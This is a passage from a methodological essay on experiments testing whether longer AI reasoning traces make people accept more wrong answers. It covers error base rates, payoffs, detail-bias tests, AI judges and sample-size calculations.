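Making half of the answers wrong is efficient, but it may also make people more alert than they would be with a model that is usually right. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, and they missed a smaller share when such cells were more common. Taking the majority verdict of seven students increased the share missed, because students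 were on average more likely than not to miss a rare cell.

If people miss wrong answers more often when those answers are rare, experiments in which half the answers are wrong will underestimate the false acceptance rate in everyday use. Researchers could test this by adding a group for whom only 10% of the answers are wrong. This group's practice questions should have the same error rate, because practice with more wrong answers could make people better at catching rare ones. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people who received feedback on a balanced set of images missed fewer of the rare cells in their real work.

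### Pay, time and the ability to check

Payment affects where people should set their threshold for accepting an answer. If every correct judgment earns the same amount, as in Palod and colleagues' study, and participants know that half of the answers are wrong, the best strategy under signal detection theory is to favor neither accepting nor rejecting (c = 0). If participants lost more money for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one, the best threshold would be stricter. Researchers need to set these payoffs before they can call a shift in c a mistake.

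A time limit affects long text more than short text. At 250 words a minute, 1,500 words take six minutes to read and 60 words take about 15 seconds. With a two-minute limit, people would have to skim the long version, and the study would measure the effect of haste as well as length. Such a limit may be realistic for raters who work quickly, but another group should have unlimited time. If people have to wait before they can decide, the wait should be the same at every length so that it can't explain a difference.

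Some participants won't read the text at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some people failed an attention test placed inside the explanation, probably because they read less closely when the AI agreed with them. Longer text probably makes more people fail, so excluding those who do would leave unusually careful readers in the long condition. It is better to analyze everyone and record how long they spent reading. In the same study, people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it, so asking for a first answer may weaken any effect of length.

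People may also be less likely to accept longer reasoning because it is harder to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users complained that long traces were repetitive and poorly structured. Some users checked steps by searching the web or comparing them with their own knowledge. A study should therefore specify which tools people may use and measure how well they can check individual steps.

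### Is the detail bias the cause?

Even if longer reasoning makes people accept more wrong answers, the cause may not be the detail bias behind the conjunction fallacy. People may believe that long arguments are usually strong, or be more inclined to believe anything that comes with an explanation. Three groups would help to separate these possibilities:

| Group | Reads | Estimates the probability that |
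|---|---|---|
| Bare | The answer | The answer is right |
| Steps | The answer and its steps | The answer is right |
| Joint | The answer and its steps | The answer and every step are right |

Either the steps group or the joint group may reasonably give higher estimates than the bare group, because the steps can be evidence for the answer. The crucial comparison is between the steps group and the joint group, which read the same text. The joint claim includes the steps as well as the answer, so it can't be more probable than the answer alone. If the joint group still gives a higher average estimate than the steps group, including the steps in the claim has made it seem more likely.

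Researchers should compare averages because an individual can rate a joint claim above the answer alone by chance. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the conjunction fallacy to random variation in people's estimates. Suppose someone's estimates average 62% for the answer and 58% for the joint claim, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. They would rate the joint claim higher about 39% of the time without being biased towards detail. Simple noise like this averages out across many people.

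Participants might also misread "and" or "probability", as some people may have in the Linda problem. Some participants should therefore estimate how many out of 100 such answers are right, and how many are both right and free of mistakes in their steps.

Another test is to add details that fit the story but carry no evidence. Suppose a coding agent reports, "The total was wrong because the loop stopped one row early." A fitting detail would be that someone had probably copied the loop from an older report with fewer rows. An irrelevant detail of similar length would be that the file is written in Python and contains about two hundred lines. The fitting detail should persuade people more if they rely on how well the parts of a story fit together, while both details should persuade them about equally if they rely on length. Researchers should attach each kind of detail equally often to right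 and wrong diagnoses, so that neither kind indicates which diagnoses are right.

Researchers could test whether people use length as a shortcut by warning them that longer explanations are no more likely to be right. If people rely on length, the warning should shrink the gap in acceptance between long and short versions. If acceptance falls equally for both, the warning has only made people more suspicious in general.

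Having people rate each step separately could show whether they overlook how doubts add up. If they do, the joint group's estimates should fall after its members rate the steps. But rating steps also makes people read more carefully, so a control group should rate each step for clarity instead.

Cai and colleagues tried five changes to the instructions for ten AI judges. The two most effective were telling the judges to decide conservatively, which raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and telling them to answer the question before judging, which raised it by 13%. Both increases are relative to judging the same explanations without the change. The results varied between models, and they don't show whether the judges had been responding to detail.

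No published study appears to have run these tests of the detail bias on people reading a model's reasoning. The nearest precedent is *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), which applies research on the conjunction fallacy to rules learned by machines and considers how the number of conditions in a rule affects its plausibility.

Tests on AI judges need newly written problems. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev chose the correct option in all 500 runs of a famous conjunction problem but the wrong one in all 500 runs of an edited version, with an average confidence of about 95% in its wrong answers. Jev may have learned the answer to the famous problem without learning the rule behind it.

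### How many people are enough?

Suppose that people accept 50% of wrong answers with short reasoning and 58% with long reasoning. Researchers usually want at least 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, from a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time. The number of wrong answers that people must judge at each length is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.08² ≈ 605

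On the standard bell curve, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no judgments vary, and 0.08 is the rise the study should detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 608, so about 610 is a sensible target.

This assumes that the judgments are independent, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If each person judges m wrong answers and the correlation between their judgments is ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.3, so the study needs about 793 judgments, or roughly 200 people, at each length. Each person should also judge four right answers, to measure the hit rate.

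A study the size of Palod and colleagues', with about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 58%, even if those judgments were independent. It could reliably detect only a difference of around 20 percentage points.

Showing both lengths to the same people would require fewer participants, because differences in their general readiness to accept answers would cancel out. If everyone judged four wrong answers at each length, about 140 people would be enough in total, instead of 400, assuming that length affects everyone about equally. However, this design lets participants compare the lengths.

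Showing that discrimination stays the same takes more data. With 610 right answers and 610 wrong ones judged at each length, the margin of error for a change in d' is about 0.2, half the difference Palod and colleagues found between bare answers and full traces. Researchers should decide in advance the largest change they will treat as negligible. At a realistic error rate, such as 10%, getting 610 judgments of wrong answers takes 6,100 judgments at each length instead of 1,220.

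More participants can't make up for too few questions, because the results may depend on the particular answers. Wu and colleagues planned their study with a statistical model that allowed for differences between claims as well as between people. They fitted it to data from a 57-person pilot, set the effects to sizes they considered plausible, and simulated experiments with 100 to 500 participants. In the simulations, 300 participants gave more than 80% power. This method suits the crossed design better than the simple formula does, because many people judge the same answers.

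### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | How people feel about an answer or a system | Whether their trust is earned |
| Overall accuracy only | How well people judge one particular mix of answers | Whether discrimination or acceptance bias changed |
| Reasoning against no reasoning, with both rates reported | Whether seeing reasoning helps or misleads people | Whether length matters |
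| Naturally long against naturally short answers | Which answers people accept in practice | Whether length is the cause |
| Same answers, with length set by a request for brevity | Whether fuller explanations change acceptance | Whether the extra words or the extra reasons matter |
| Same answers, restated or padded, with length crossed with correctness | Whether length without new evidence changes each rate | Whether the detail bias is the cause |
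| One trace cut at fixed points | Whether seeing more of a real trace changes each rate | Whether length or the missing content matters |
| Crossed design with only 10% of answers wrong | How many wrong answers people accept when errors are rare | Small effects, unless the study is very large |
| Same text, with the answer judged alone or jointly with its steps | Whether including the steps makes a claim seem more probable | Whether people accept more wrong answers as a result |
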